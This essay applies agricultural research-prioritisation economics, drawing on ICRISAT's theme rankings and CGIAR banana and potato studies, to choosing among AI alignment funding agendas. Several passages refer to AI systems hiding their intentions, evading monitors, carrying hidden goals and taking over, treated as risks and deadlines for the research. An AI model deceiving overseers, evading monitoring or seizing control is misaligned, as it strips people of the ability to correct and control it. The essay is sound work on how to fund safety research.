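### ICRISAT's research themes

Fuglie and colleagues describe two cases in which CGIAR programs used this kind of analysis to choose projects. The earlier was in the 1990s, when ICRISAT assessed more than 50 possible projects on natural resources and on crops such as groundnuts, sorghum and chickpeas. The analysis supplied the economic efficiency criterion for the institute's scoring exercise.

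ICRISAT's scientists wrote a protocol for each research theme, in which they estimated the yield gain, the added cost to farmers, the probability of success, the delay before farmers could use the results, and the highest likely adoption rate. The institute's economists valued the extra grain and fodder, subtracted the farmers' added costs, and multiplied the result by the area planted, the probability of success and the adoption rate. They held prices constant, so they could not tell how consumers and farmers would share the gains, but this assumption has little effect on the total.

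Ndjeunga and Bantilan reproduce the ranking of 57 themes for the institute's core budget. The table shows seven of them, with the net benefit per dollar of research cost in the last column.

| Theme | Overall rank | Net present value ($ million) | Net benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating stored seed collections | 1 | 79.1 | 101.9 |
| Drought in chickpeas | 3 | 265.2 | 113.7 |
| Managing aflatoxin, a fungal poison, in groundnuts | 9 | 19.7 | 6.4 |
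| Wilt in chickpeas | 11 | 63.9 | 114.2 |
| Root rots in chickpeas | 20 | 41.3 | 70.3 |
| Suboptimal chickpea yields | 43 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Peanut mottle virus | 57 | 3.9 | 3.5 |

Among the themes with estimates, the net benefit per dollar ranges from 0.5 to 134.7. This range is so wide that even rough estimates could separate the best themes from the worst. But nine themes have no estimate, including studies of farmers' preferences and of how the institute should allocate its resources. These had to be ranked by something other than economic benefit.

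Ndjeunga and Bantilan think the main advantage of the exercise was showing what a budget cut would cost. If the institute's core budget fell from $19.7 million to $19.0 million, it would lose the last three themes, which had a combined net present value of $35.7 million.

The same list also shows how much economic benefit the institute was willing to give up for its other objectives. Instead of dropping the last three themes, it could have saved about the same amount by dropping four that ranked higher overall: bud necrosis virus and armyworms in groundnuts, suboptimal chickpea yields, and cold damage in sorghum. These four had a combined net present value of only $4.2 million, but outranked the last three because of their scores for equity, international reach and sustainability. By keeping them, the institute would have given up about $31 million in expected benefits. That might have been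 the right choice, but the size of the loss would not have been visible from a score of 1.63 against 1.55.

### Bananas, potatoes and other root crops

In the later case, a CGIAR program assessed research options for cassava, bananas, potatoes, sweet potatoes and yams between 2012 and 2014. *Prioritizing international agricultural research investments* (Pemsl, Staver and colleagues, 2022) describes how the program surveyed experts worldwide about growers' main problems, chose research options that might solve them, and used economic surplus models to estimate each option's costs and benefits. Fuglie and colleagues count 33 projects, while CGIAR's *Strategic research priority assessment toolkit* counts 37 options.

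The budget for a project to help banana growers recover from bunchy top virus shows the detail involved. CGIAR centers would spend about $34 million over nine years on scientists, students, fieldwork and equipment. The economists doubled this to allow for equal spending by national institutes, then added the cost of getting results to farmers, at $50 per new hectare for improved varieties and $80 for farming practices, which take more explaining.

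The next table shows seven of the banana results from CGIAR's *Results*. They cover 25 years and assume half the adoption that experts predicted. The rate of return is the yearly interest rate that the research would earn as an investment.

| Research option | Net present value ($ million) | Rate of return (%) | People leaving poverty (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming practices against Xanthomonas wilt | 1,980 | 76 | 1,611 |
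| Recovery from bunchy top virus | 1,340 | 63 | 638 |
| Releasing resistant plantains | 1,111 | 64 | 247 |
| Quarantine against Fusarium wilt (most favorable case) | 301 | 14 | 836 |
| Breeding new resistant plantains | 295 | 29 | 390 |
| Genetically modified varieties against Xanthomonas wilt | 106 | 38 | 155 |
| Breeding new resistant highland bananas | 99 | 23 | 953 |

Quarantine has almost three times the net present value of the genetically modified varieties but a much lower rate of return. The two measures differ partly because a large, expensive project can produce more total benefit but less per dollar. CGIAR advises against ranking by net present value alone, since the research costs ranged from $2.8 million to $47.7 million.

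Breeding new highland bananas has the lowest net present value in the table but would lift the second-largest number of people out of poverty, because all the farmers who would adopt them are in Africa. An economic surplus estimate weights a dollar's gain equally whoever receives it and measures consumers' gains by what they are able to pay, so a funder who cares mainly about poverty needs a separate estimate of each program's effect on poverty.

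Releasing resistant plantains looks nearly four times as valuable as breeding new ones. CGIAR warns that this kind of analysis favors research that is already well advanced, because it ignores money already spent, the results arrive sooner, and scientists can be more confident of success. The analysis is the right way to decide how to spend the next dollar, but it does not show that the older line of research was the better idea at the start. A funder who always follows it may never begin anything new.

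All the options in the five-crop study had a positive net present value and a rate of return above 10%, even with the lower adoption. For bananas, the economists also cut adoption to a quarter of the experts' prediction, and every option still passed. These results suggest that the research is worth doing, but they are a weak test of the ranking, because cutting adoption by the same proportion for every option can hardly change their order. To test the order, the economists would have needed to cut adoption for only one option, as would happen if farmers accepted new plantains but refused genetically modified ones.

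In *Comparing modeling approaches for assessing priorities in international agricultural research*, Petsakos, Hareau and colleagues (2018) ran a more demanding test on potato technologies. They compared the usual surplus model, which covers one crop in one country at a time, with a multi-period model of world markets for many crops, which they ran under different scenarios of the future. The ranking depended on the data describing each technology and not on the scenario, though the size of the benefits varied considerably between scenarios. Ignoring the effects on countries outside the target group greatly overstated the net benefits.

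For a planner who only wants a ranking, this suggests working on the estimates for each technology before building a more detailed model of the world. That conclusion may not apply to alignment funders. Higher demand for potatoes makes all potato technologies more valuable, so their order need not change. But if AI systems learn to hide their intentions, interpretability could become much more valuable and some kinds of monitoring could become useless.

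### What would a funder measure instead of surplus?

A funder who applied the market model directly to alignment would measure only the least important part of the benefit. Research can make safety measures cheaper, and developers would then probably use more of them. Suppose AI companies spend $100 million a year on monitoring their agents and research cuts the cost by 10%. With the elasticities from the potato example, the gain is again $10.2 million, and the companies do 3.3% more monitoring. If that extra monitoring prevents a catastrophe, the $10.2 million does not include the value of the lives saved, because those people were not buying monitoring.

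Reduction in the probability of catastrophe is a more natural unit. To use it, a funder has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, the date by which it would have to occur, and what would happen without the research.

This unit also allows a simple check on the inputs. The invented $20 million monitoring program in the scoring example would remove 4.8% of the expected harm from misalignment. If the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by 2030 is about 17%, as the MIT survey implied, the program would lower it by about 0.8 percentage points. The $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 would pay for 17 such programs. If each removed 4.8% of the remaining risk, that one year of grants would eliminate more than half of the total risk.

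Hardly anyone in the field would believe that. Either the figures for the program are too generous, or very few opportunities are that good. A funder who used the figures only to rank monitoring against theory, without converting them into a total, might not have noticed the problem.

### One extra researcher as a unit

Another approach is to ask people to compare options directly, without estimating the probability of catastrophe. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a blogger's survey of readers with experience in alignment. It measured the options in units of one extra technical alignment researcher, of the kind that a training program such as MATS produces. Sixty-one people replied, and the blogger discarded 11 responses, mostly because the respondents had failed a comprehension question.

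By the median answer, giving $1 million to a good grantmaker was worth as much as eight extra researchers, or $125,000 per researcher. The table shows other values calculated from the medians.

| Good | Value in researchers |
|---|---|
| A typical AI policy worker | 0.7 |
| An AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| A technical AI academic | 5 |
| A 5-point improvement in a large AI company's approach to safety | 20 |
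| A 5-point improvement in US government AI policy | 65 |

A commenter found the last figure extremely implausible. It implies that about $8.1 million, or 13 academics, is worth as much as a noticeable improvement in the policy of a government that can regulate all the leading American AI companies. The blogger mostly agreed, but argued in the figure's defense that the best AI think tanks ask for $2 million to $5 million and seem fairly influential, so perhaps $8 million could improve policy that much. If so, the valuation makes sense, because money is worth at least as much as the best thing it can buy. But then the answer depends on respondents' guesses about what think tanks can achieve, and is weak evidence of how much good government policy matters.

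The unit is also poorly defined. One commenter guessed that researchers who fit the survey's description of "extraordinary" could differ in impact by a factor of 10,000 or more. Another pointed out that nobody had clearly defined a 5% improvement in policy, and that any clarification would change the answers a great deal. The blogger later supplied the survey's definition but conceded that it was still poor. Even so, separating policy and technical respondents, or giving more weight to experienced ones, made little difference to the results.

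Readers also tried to use the survey to judge a real program, MATS. One said the rounded value of $100,000 per researcher is four to five times what it costs MATS to add one trainee to a cohort, which suggests a benefit-cost ratio of four or five and a reason to expand the program. Another objected that respondents had valued a typical graduate, while extra money would pay for the next person on the list, who is probably weaker. Many trainees have also spent hundreds of hours learning about the field beforehand, and somebody has to pay for that time. The first reader replied that mentors choose trainees by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same people, so an extra place can bring in a mentor whose preferred candidates nobody else had picked. Because the survey was about typical graduates, it could not settle this disagreement about marginal return, the benefit of the next dollar.

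A more basic limitation is that the survey treats "a technical alignment researcher" as a single good, so a funder can't use it to decide whether the next researcher should work on theory or interpretability. A new survey could ask how many additional interpretability researchers are worth one additional theorist. Respondents would find this easier to answer than estimating the probability of catastrophe, but their answers would be harder to check, since each respondent could have different reasons for the same number.

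### Adoption by a few developers

In the banana study, adoption affected the benefits more than any other input, and a planner could treat it as a smooth quantity. For alignment, an estimate of 50% adoption may mean that half the industry will use a method, or that there is an even chance that a regulator will require everybody to use it. The expected benefit is the same in both cases if the benefit is proportional to adoption, but it may not be. If a single unsafe system is enough to cause a catastrophe, protecting half the industry could provide much less than half the benefit of protecting all of it.

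Adoption also depends on what the research achieves. A monitoring method that doubles the cost of running an agent will have few users unless a law requires it, while one that adds 1% may spread quickly. Research that makes an existing method cheaper could therefore prevent more harm than research that makes it slightly more accurate.

The counterfactual is especially important with so few users. If a developer would have invented the same method a year later, the foundation's grant bought one year of protection. If the developer would never have published it, the grant may also have protected the users of every other company's models. A company can lose an advantage when its rivals adopt its safety method, even though the public gains, just as an exporting country can lose when competitors copy its new crop variety. Foundations have reason to value those spillovers more than companies do.

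### Harmful spillovers into AI capabilities

Alignment research can also make AI systems more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn language models into commercial products. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reports that alignment research and capabilities research are "not viewed as mutually exclusive". If more capable systems arrive before anyone can control them, some alignment research could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

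Economists normally account for harmful side effects by estimating their cost and subtracting it from the benefit. Suppose the $100 million harvest consists of a million tons, and each ton causes $30 of water pollution. Research that raises output by 3.3% adds about $1 million of pollution, which reduces the gain from $10.2 million to $9.2 million. The pollution would have to cost about $305 per ton, about three times the price of the crop, to cancel the benefit.

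In alignment, the side effect can easily be as large as the benefit, because both are changes in the same risk. If an interpretability program would prevent 1% of the expected harm but would add 0.7% by helping developers build more dangerous systems, the net benefit is 0.3%. If the added harm is really 1.2%, the program does more harm than good. A moderate error in either estimate can change the sign of the result, which rarely happens in evaluations of potato research.

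Avoiding all research that could improve capabilities would exclude much of what developers want to use. A company has a commercial reason to adopt a method that makes models more reliable as well as safer, so the same property that creates the harmful spillover may raise adoption from 20% to 90%. The calculation should include both effects, because a funder who deducts for capabilities without adding anything for adoption will favor research that developers are less likely to use. The counterfactual also matters for the spillover, since the grant only brought the capability improvement forward if developers would soon have made it themselves.

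### Are the numbers invented?

Nobody has measured how much an interpretability method reduces catastrophic risk, so many people would object that these estimates are guesses and that multiplying them only gives a more complicated guess.

The ranges of the estimates support this objection. Suppose experts think a $20 million program to detect deception has a 10% to 50% chance of success. They also think success would prevent 2% to 20% of the expected harm if everyone adopted the method, and that developers responsible for 20% to 80% of the risk would adopt it. None of these ranges seems unreasonable. Multiplying the low ends gives a 0.04% reduction in expected harm, and multiplying the high ends gives 8%, which is 200 times as much.

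The three estimates are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they are independent and spread evenly over their ranges on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of results still covers a factor of about 20. That is too much uncertainty to rank two programs whose true benefits differ by a factor of two. It would matter less if alignment programs differed as much as ICRISAT's themes, but nobody knows whether they do. The best of ICRISAT's themes had an expected net benefit per dollar about 270 times that of the worst.

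Defenders of the method reply that a funder who avoids these numbers still relies on implicit estimates, such as congruence's assumption that opportunities are equal. In the surplus calculation, the planner must write down the chance of success, the effect, the level of adoption and the side effects, so someone who knows better can object to a specific estimate.

This reply is partly persuasive. Stating an assumption openly makes it easier to correct, but only if someone has evidence to correct it with. Alignment has few past results to check estimates against.

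The method is more useful when a funder works backward from a decision. In the scoring example, the monitoring program removed 0.24% of the expected harm per million dollars. If the other estimates are right, the $5 million theory program would match that with a 4.8% chance of success. Experts who cannot agree on whether the chance is 2% or 20% may still agree on whether it is above 5%. If they all put it above 5%, the funder can choose theory without an exact figure. If they disagree, the funder knows which question to investigate before making the grant.

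Working backward does not help when people disagree about the model, as they do about whether advanced systems will evade any monitor. If one side thinks monitoring would prevent almost no harm and the other thinks it would prevent 10% of it, averaging the estimates to 5% would produce a ranking that neither side believes. It is better to rank the grants under each estimate and see which would be funded in both cases.

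Economists disagree about the level at which this effort is worthwhile. Alston and colleagues would use formal methods mainly to compare broad programs, while Fuglie and colleagues would reserve full benefit-cost analysis for projects within a program, where managers and scientists know enough to estimate the inputs. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a project, since some of the banana "projects" would cost tens of millions of dollars. For alignment, Fuglie and colleagues' advice seems safer. Two interpretability projects that address the same risk and would have the same users differ mainly in cost, chance of success and effect. A comparison between interpretability and theory also depends on what kind of AI systems people will build, which scientists working on either agenda have no special knowledge of.

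## Timing: research lags and deadlines

A new wheat variety that farmers can plant in three years is worth more than an equally good one available in fifteen. Agricultural economists account for this by estimating a program's benefit separately for each year, from the start of the research until farmers abandon the result. Alignment funders need to do the same, but an alignment result may also arrive too late to be of any use.

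### The life of a research result

Alston and colleagues divide this period into stages. During the research lag, the program costs money and produces no benefits. Adoption then rises to a ceiling, stays there for a while, and falls as the result goes out of date. In the simplest version, called the trapezoid, adoption rises and falls in straight lines. If the research takes five years and adoption then rises for eight years, stays level for ten and falls for seven, the program affects harvests until year 30. This is realistic, since Alston and colleagues cite an estimate that the effects of research on American farm productivity last at least 30 years.

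The main alternative is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and allows for a slow start:

A(t) = C / (1 + e^−(α + βt))

A(t) is adoption t years after release, C is the ceiling, and α and β determine where the curve starts and how fast it climbs. A planner can draw the curve from three estimates. If adoption starts at 1%, levels off at 60%, and reaches 30% after six years, the curve gives 7% after three years and 53% after nine. A straight line from zero to 60% over twelve years also reaches 30% after six, but it gives 15% after three years and 45% after nine. A planner who uses the straight line therefore credits the program with about twice the benefit in year three.

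Research results lose value when, for example, pests adapt to a resistant variety or something better replaces that variety. Planners may assume that a result keeps its full value until a particular year and then loses all of it, loses the same amount every year, or loses the same proportion every year. Alston and colleagues mention evidence that about a third of American research on farm production only maintains earlier gains.

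Alignment results could follow any of these patterns. Looking for harmful plans in a model's written reasoning would suddenly stop working if developers switched to models that do not reason in words. Tests for dangerous capabilities would lose value more gradually, as newer models passed more of them, and somebody would have to pay for harder tests.

Planners discount future benefits. At 5% a year, $1 million is worth $784,000 today if it arrives in five years and $377,000 if it arrives in twenty. Because discounting reduces the value of the most distant benefits most, Alston and colleagues consider accurate estimates of the research lag and adoption more important than accurate estimates of depreciation.

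Even in agriculture, the lag is hard to estimate. The US Department of Agriculture cut its estimates of the yearly return on research by 10 percentage points because many products reach the market only six to eight years after scientists have spent most of the money. It thinks the lag is probably longer for basic research. Alston, Craig and Pardey (1998) observe in *Dynamics in the Creation and Depreciation of Knowledge* that statistical studies have typically imposed arbitrary limits on the lag's length and shape, even though economists had decades of harvest data. Alignment funders have no comparable data.

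### How a ranking without dates goes wrong

The net efficiency index leaves out when benefits start and stop, and so does a scoring model unless timing is one of its criteria.

Two hypothetical programs cost $2 million each. Pest control would produce benefits of $4 million a year and breeding $5 million, so breeding ranks first, with an index of 2.5 against 2. But farmers could use the pest-control method from year 3 and the new variety only from year 13. If each stays in use for 20 years, the benefits at a 5% discount rate are worth $45 million today for pest control and $35 million for breeding. If insects become resistant and the pest-control method fails after five years, its benefits fall to $16 million and breeding ranks first again.

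A planner can correct the index by multiplying it by the sum of the discount factors for the years in which farmers use the result. If farmers use each result for 20 years, this sum is 11.3 for pest control and 6.9 for the new variety.

In the 2025 survey of AI safety research, a respondent who thought an agenda would make little progress within the two-year limit could not indicate whether it needed three years or fifteen.

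### Adding a deadline

Delays reduce the benefits of agricultural research but seldom eliminate them. But a method for detecting deception in AI systems may be worth very little if it is ready only after developers have deployed systems that can deceive people and take control.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the deadline arrives at a constant rate h, so the chance that it has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). Agenda A takes two years and its result is worth 1 if it is in time. Agenda B takes eight years and its result is worth 4. Late results are worth nothing. B has the higher expected value if

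4 × e^(−8h) > 1 × e^(−2h)

This is true when h is below ln(4)/6, or about 23% a year. (Because h is a continuous rate, this means a 21% chance that the deadline arrives in any one year, if it hasn't already.) At that threshold, the median deadline, ln(2)/h, is three years, and both agendas have an expected value of 0.63.

Counting doublings gives the same answer without logarithms. B is worth four times as much as A, or two doublings, and takes six years longer, so they are equal if the chance of being in time halves every three years. An agenda that took six years longer than A and was worth only twice as much would be the better choice only if the median deadline were more than six years away. If it were worth 16 times as much, the median deadline would only have to be more than a year and a half away.

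In this model, h has exactly the same effect as a discount rate. A 5% discount rate is equivalent to a median deadline about 14 years away, so a funder who expects the deadline around 2040 can treat time much as an agricultural planner does. Alston and colleagues advise against raising the discount rate to allow for uncertainty. This is good advice for most risks, such as the risk that an experiment fails, but a deadline with a constant rate is an exception because it reduces the expected benefit by the same proportion every year.

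The rate also determines how much a funder should pay to finish a project sooner. Alston and colleagues note that scientists often know better what it would take to speed up a project than what they could do with a larger budget. They suggest asking how much extra money would let a project finish a year earlier with the same chance of success. If the median deadline is three years away, finishing a year earlier raises the expected value by 26%, so the funder could reasonably pay up to 26% more. If the median deadline is 14 years away, the increase is only 5%.

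### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters disagree enough to reverse the order of A and B. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent training language models from human feedback. He told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in control, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

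In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Christiano puts the risk of takeover within a year at around 10%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). He puts the risk of takeover within three years at near 50% if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*, 2026).

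In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind thinks there is about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

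The table converts each forecast into a constant rate and gives the expected value of B as a multiple of A's.

| Forecast | Event | Rate per year (%) | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil: median of 2040 | Full automation | 5 | 3.0 |
| Christiano: 10% within a year | Takeover | 11 | 2.1 |
| Erdil: 20% before 2029 | AI better than any expert | 11 | 2.1 |
| Christiano: near 50% within three years, without proactive steps | Takeover | 23 | 1.0 |
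| Kokotajlo: above 50% before 2029 | AI better than any expert | Above 33 | Below 0.55 |
| Christiano: one in three within a year, without slowing down | Superintelligence | 41 | 0.35 |

According to Patel, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different, since either would call for a serious plan. But a funder choosing between A and B would choose B using Erdil's number and A using Kokotajlo's. Christiano's estimates alone could support either choice, depending on which event the funder treats as the deadline.

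A funder needs to forecast the last date on which developers could still use the result, which is not quite the same as any of these events. That date could fall months before a takeover, if developers have already trained the system that will carry it out, or years after the first superintelligence, if its developers keep it contained. Full automation also matters because AI systems that can do all the work of human researchers could complete B themselves, so a grant made today would only make the result arrive sooner.

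A low risk of takeover is also ambiguous, because it could mean that dangerous systems are a long way off, which favors B, or that they will arrive soon and probably turn out to be safe, which makes both agendas less valuable. The yearly risk is also unlikely to be constant. Christiano's estimates of 10% in the first year and 50% over three years would imply about 25% in each of the second and third years, although the two estimates make different assumptions about what companies will do.

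The forecasts are therefore only a rough guide to h, and two other features of the calculation may matter as much. One is the assumption that late results are worthless. Suppose they keep a tenth of their value, perhaps because some developers have not yet deployed dangerous systems. At the highest rate in the table, B then has a higher expected value than A (0.54 compared with 0.50), even though B has only a 4% chance of being in time.

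The other is how the funder combines conflicting forecasts. A funder who considers the highest and lowest rates in the table equally likely might average them, get 23%, and conclude that A and B are tied. Averaging the values at those two rates instead gives 1.4 for B and 0.7 for A. Choosing B loses only about 0.3 if the deadline is near, because A would probably be late as well, but gains about 1.8 if the deadline is far away.

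### When AI does some of the research

The example treats the two years for A and the eight for B as fixed, but AI is now shortening some kinds of research much more than others. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave theory the lowest average tractability rating of the five agendas, 3.0 out of 5. They gave those ratings by March 2025, before AI systems began solving famous mathematical problems.

According to djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, AI systems and mathematicians relying heavily on them have solved dozens of open problems in a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November 2026 with the company's internal models. In mid-2025, the most prominent achievement was gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026),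 in *On mass-produced math*, describe a single release in which OpenAI published 372 results after giving its model about 4,000 problems. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $1,000 to $11,000. The $10 million in the survey's tractability question would then pay for at least 900 successes.

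The low ratings are therefore out of date for any part of alignment theory that consists of proving precisely stated theorems. In much of the field, however, theorists still have to decide how to define "deception" or "a model's goal" mathematically, and then find out whether a theorem's assumptions hold for real systems. The results in mathematics are weaker evidence about how fast AI can do either task. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of even the 372 results, though he had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas.

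Suppose B is a theory agenda that takes eight years: three to find the right definitions, four to prove the main theorems and one to test them on real models. If AI reduces the proofs to a few days, B takes four years. It is then only two years slower than A and is the better choice unless the median deadline is less than a year away. Even at the highest rate in the table, B would be worth nearly twice as much as A. But AI might also shorten A, which could be a set of new evaluations, from two years to six months. The break-even median deadline would then be a year and nine months away, and at the highest rate A and B would be worth almost the same.

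If AI halved every research lag and also halved the time left before the deadline, the ranking of agendas would stay the same. The ranking changes only when AI shortens some of these times more than others. AI may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, because developers can often measure capabilities with a test score. Alignment researchers would then have less time relative to the work they need to do, and quick agendas would gain on slow ones.

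Some people expect AI to do most alignment research as well. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. The main difficulty is checking the AI systems' work. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete proof that a computer can check. Nobody has an equivalent check for the claim that a new model has no hidden goals, and people may have reason to distrust the system that produced the claim. A funder who expects AI to do the research should therefore give more weight to scalable oversight.

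A funder could also postpone some research until AI makes it cheaper. With a median deadline of three years, a year's delay loses 21% of the expected value, so waiting is worthwhile only if the same money will buy at least 26% more research next year. The cost of proofs may well fall that quickly. Funders have less reason to expect such a fall in the cost of training new theorists or running experiments that must continue for a long time.

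### How often should priorities change?

A ranking of alignment agendas can become outdated within a year or two, but a funder who revises it constantly will also waste money. Weltagrarbericht's *Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology* acknowledges that formal priority setting is expensive and slow, but adds that funding a project with little value or little chance of success can cost even more.

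The larger cost usually comes from acting on the new ranking, because staff need retraining and new buildings and equipment take time to become productive. Alston and colleagues note that these costs probably rise with the speed of the change, so research systems that grow or change quickly have higher average costs. They found that most studies of research priorities considered these costs only informally or ignored them. In alignment, an interpretability researcher can probably move to monitoring within months, but may need years to become a good theorist.

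Stopping a program early also loses the results it was about to produce. Suppose a funder expected a $10 million program to prevent 1% of the harm from misalignment, but after spending $8 million lowers that estimate to 0.5%. Finishing the program would take another $2 million and so prevent 0.25% of the harm per million dollars, while a new program would prevent 0.15% per million. The funder should finish the old program first, even though it would prevent only 0.05% per million of its total cost.

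Frequent changes also put slow agendas at a disadvantage, even if the funder doesn't intend it. If every agenda has a 20% chance each year of losing its funding in a reshuffle, a two-year project has a 64% chance of finishing and an eight-year project only 17%. Under those conditions, A and B would be almost equal even without an AI deadline. Researchers who expect such reshuffles have good reason to propose only short projects.

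A funder can reduce these costs by updating estimates often and moving money less often. Revising a few lags, costs and deadline forecasts every few months takes little time and disrupts nobody's work. Sudden overhauls may seldom be necessary. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put them all out of work. If so, AI will change the estimates for some agendas well before others, and the funder can revise them one at a time.

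Many revisions will not change the ranking. In the original example, B remains the better choice if the funder's median deadline falls from 14 years to six, but not if it falls from four years to two. When a revision reverses the order, the funder can let current projects reach a useful stopping point and apply the new ranking to new grants. For an agenda like B, the best time to reconsider may be after the first three years, when the funder can see whether the theorists have workable definitions.

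## Bias and gaming in expert estimates

A plant breeder who estimates a breeding program's chance of success often works for that program. Scoring and economic surplus analysis both depend on forecasts from people in this position, and even congruence requires someone to decide what counts as a program and how to measure its value. Planners can't easily replace these experts, because hardly anyone else knows enough to make the estimates.

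### How planners ask for estimates

Alston and colleagues provide forms for collecting scientists' estimates. The cover sheet records who answered, what they work on, who interviewed them and when. The next forms establish how many scientists and how much money each program has now, since forecasts are comparable only if the scientists making them have the same budget in mind.

To estimate yields, the interviewer shows the scientist a graph of past yields. The scientist marks the lowest, most likely and highest yield for a future year on the same graph, under the current budget, a budget 15% larger, and no research. A scientist who expects yields to rise twice as fast as they ever have can see this immediately and has to explain why. Other forms cover the extra costs to farmers, the years until release, and adoption.

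The no-research estimate is easy to get wrong. Suppose farmers now harvest 2.0 tons of wheat per hectare, and scientists expect 2.4 tons in ten years if the program continues. That is 20% more than today. But if a spreading disease would otherwise cut yields to 1.8 tons, the program's gain is 33%, and if farmers would reach 2.2 tons anyway with varieties from a neighboring country, it is only 9%. Alston and colleagues warn that scientists are likely to compare the future with the present unless the interviewer questions them carefully. Some also take "without research" to mean without research by anybody, instead of without the program under discussion.

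Scientists also disagree about what "success" means, so two breeders with identical beliefs could give very different estimates of its probability. Some scientists have taken it to mean finishing the planned trials, whether or not farmers gain anything. Alston and colleagues prefer to ask for the range of possible gains, assume a triangular distribution over it, and calculate the chance of success from a stated definition. Suppose a breeder expects a yield gain between 0 and 30%, most likely 10%. The chance of success is then 92% if success means a gain of at least 5%, and 17% if it means at least 20%.

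Planners often collect such judgments in anonymous Delphi rounds, as the MIT survey of AI risks did. In the version Alston and colleagues describe for setting weights, policymakers see the group's average after each round and may meet in later rounds to defend their answers.

The Independent Science and Partnership Council, which advises the CGIAR on science, credits anonymity with preventing senior or forceful people from dominating (*Strengthening Strategy and Results Framework through prioritization*, 2012). It also notes that answers converge from round to round and that the outcome can depend on how the organizers frame and run the process. Participants may converge because they have learned from each other's reasons or because they dislike standing out. The final ratings look the same either way, so organizers should keep the first-round ratings and ask people why they changed them.

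### Honest optimism

Scientists can overestimate benefits without meaning to mislead anyone. Breeders see their results mostly on experiment stations, where yields are typically higher than on farms. Alston and colleagues report that gains are often larger there as well, so a breeder who describes trial results accurately may still overstate what farmers will get. Reducing every gain in proportion to the gap between station and farm yields would probably overcorrect.

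Accurate estimates can also add up to an inflated total. Two breeding teams may each correctly expect its new variety to raise yields by 10%, but a farmer can plant only one variety in a given field. Alston and colleagues suggest bringing the teams together to estimate their combined effect.

Programs may also take credit for results that depend on other people's money. The Independent Science and Partnership Council cites an estimate that the CGIAR's expected impacts would require others to invest an additional ten times what the CGIAR spends on research. At that ratio, a program that counted the full benefit but only its own costs would overstate the benefit per dollar by a factor of 11.

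Ranking adds its own upward bias, which economists call the winner's curse, even if no expert is optimistic. Suppose ten programs are equally good, and experts' estimates of their benefits are right on average, with a standard deviation of 30%. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 46% too high on average, and the planner will fund that program.

### Inflation by people seeking funds

A scientist who knows that a higher estimate will bring in money has a reason to give one. Alston and colleagues think scientists are more likely to overestimate than underestimate the effects of research, partly from optimism and partly because "they have a stake in a favorable analysis". Because these estimates are multiplied together, a scientist who raises the yield gain, the chance of success and the adoption rate by 25% each nearly doubles the expected benefit, even though none of the three numbers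 looks implausible.

The prediction that scientists strategically inflate their estimates is based on incentives, and it is hard to test. Forecasts that turn out too high don't prove it, because honest optimism also produces them. Comparing the same scientists' estimates when money depends on the answer and when it doesn't would provide better evidence.

Exaggerated benefits are hard to detect when a proposal doesn't explain how they will come about. By 2012 the Independent Science and Partnership Council had assessed proposals for the CGIAR's new research programs and found a large gap between the planned research and any clear account of how it would reduce poverty or hunger, improve nutrition, or protect natural resources. The council criticized the missing explanations but did not say that the programs had promised implausible results, so its assessment doesn't document a case of exaggeration.

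### Criteria and categories that favor a program

Agricultural economists have better evidence of criteria that favor some programs. In their review of scoring studies, Alston and colleagues found that planners had used "current program capacity" as a measure of efficiency and "political visibility" as a measure of fairness. The first gives points to programs that are already well staffed, and the second to crops that politicians notice. This doesn't prove that anybody chose the criteria to favor those programs, since a planner might honestly believe that a well-staffed program will produce results sooner.

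The kind of evidence planners require can have a similar effect. The Independent Science and Partnership Council describes a debate in health research about chronic diseases, which often have several interacting causes. Planners who want firm statistical evidence of cause and effect tend to favor research on one cause at a time, and so may neglect the influence of behavior, environment and society.

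Whoever draws up the categories can also influence the results before anyone gives a rating. In the congruence calculation for alignment, splitting interpretability into fourteen lines of work made it look underfunded instead of overstaffed. The UK AI Security Institute has a harmless reason for describing its own staff's areas in more detail, but an applicant whose specialty has four entries on a funder's list still has an advantage over one whose specialty has none.

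### Weights adjusted after the results

A small change in weights can change the winner. In the earlier example with maize, potatoes and beans, policymakers gave 100 points to living standards and 50 to the other two objectives together, and maize came first. If they had given the other two a total of 80 points, divided in the same proportions, potatoes would have come first. Nobody can show that 50 is right and 80 is wrong, since weights express what people want. Somebody who favors potatoes and has seen the scores could therefore change the result by arguing for 30 more points for those two objectives.

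Planners have adjusted weights after seeing results. The CGIAR's committee did so before it capped them in 1992, though apparently not to protect existing budgets. Banning all later changes would also stop people from correcting weights whose effects they had not foreseen.

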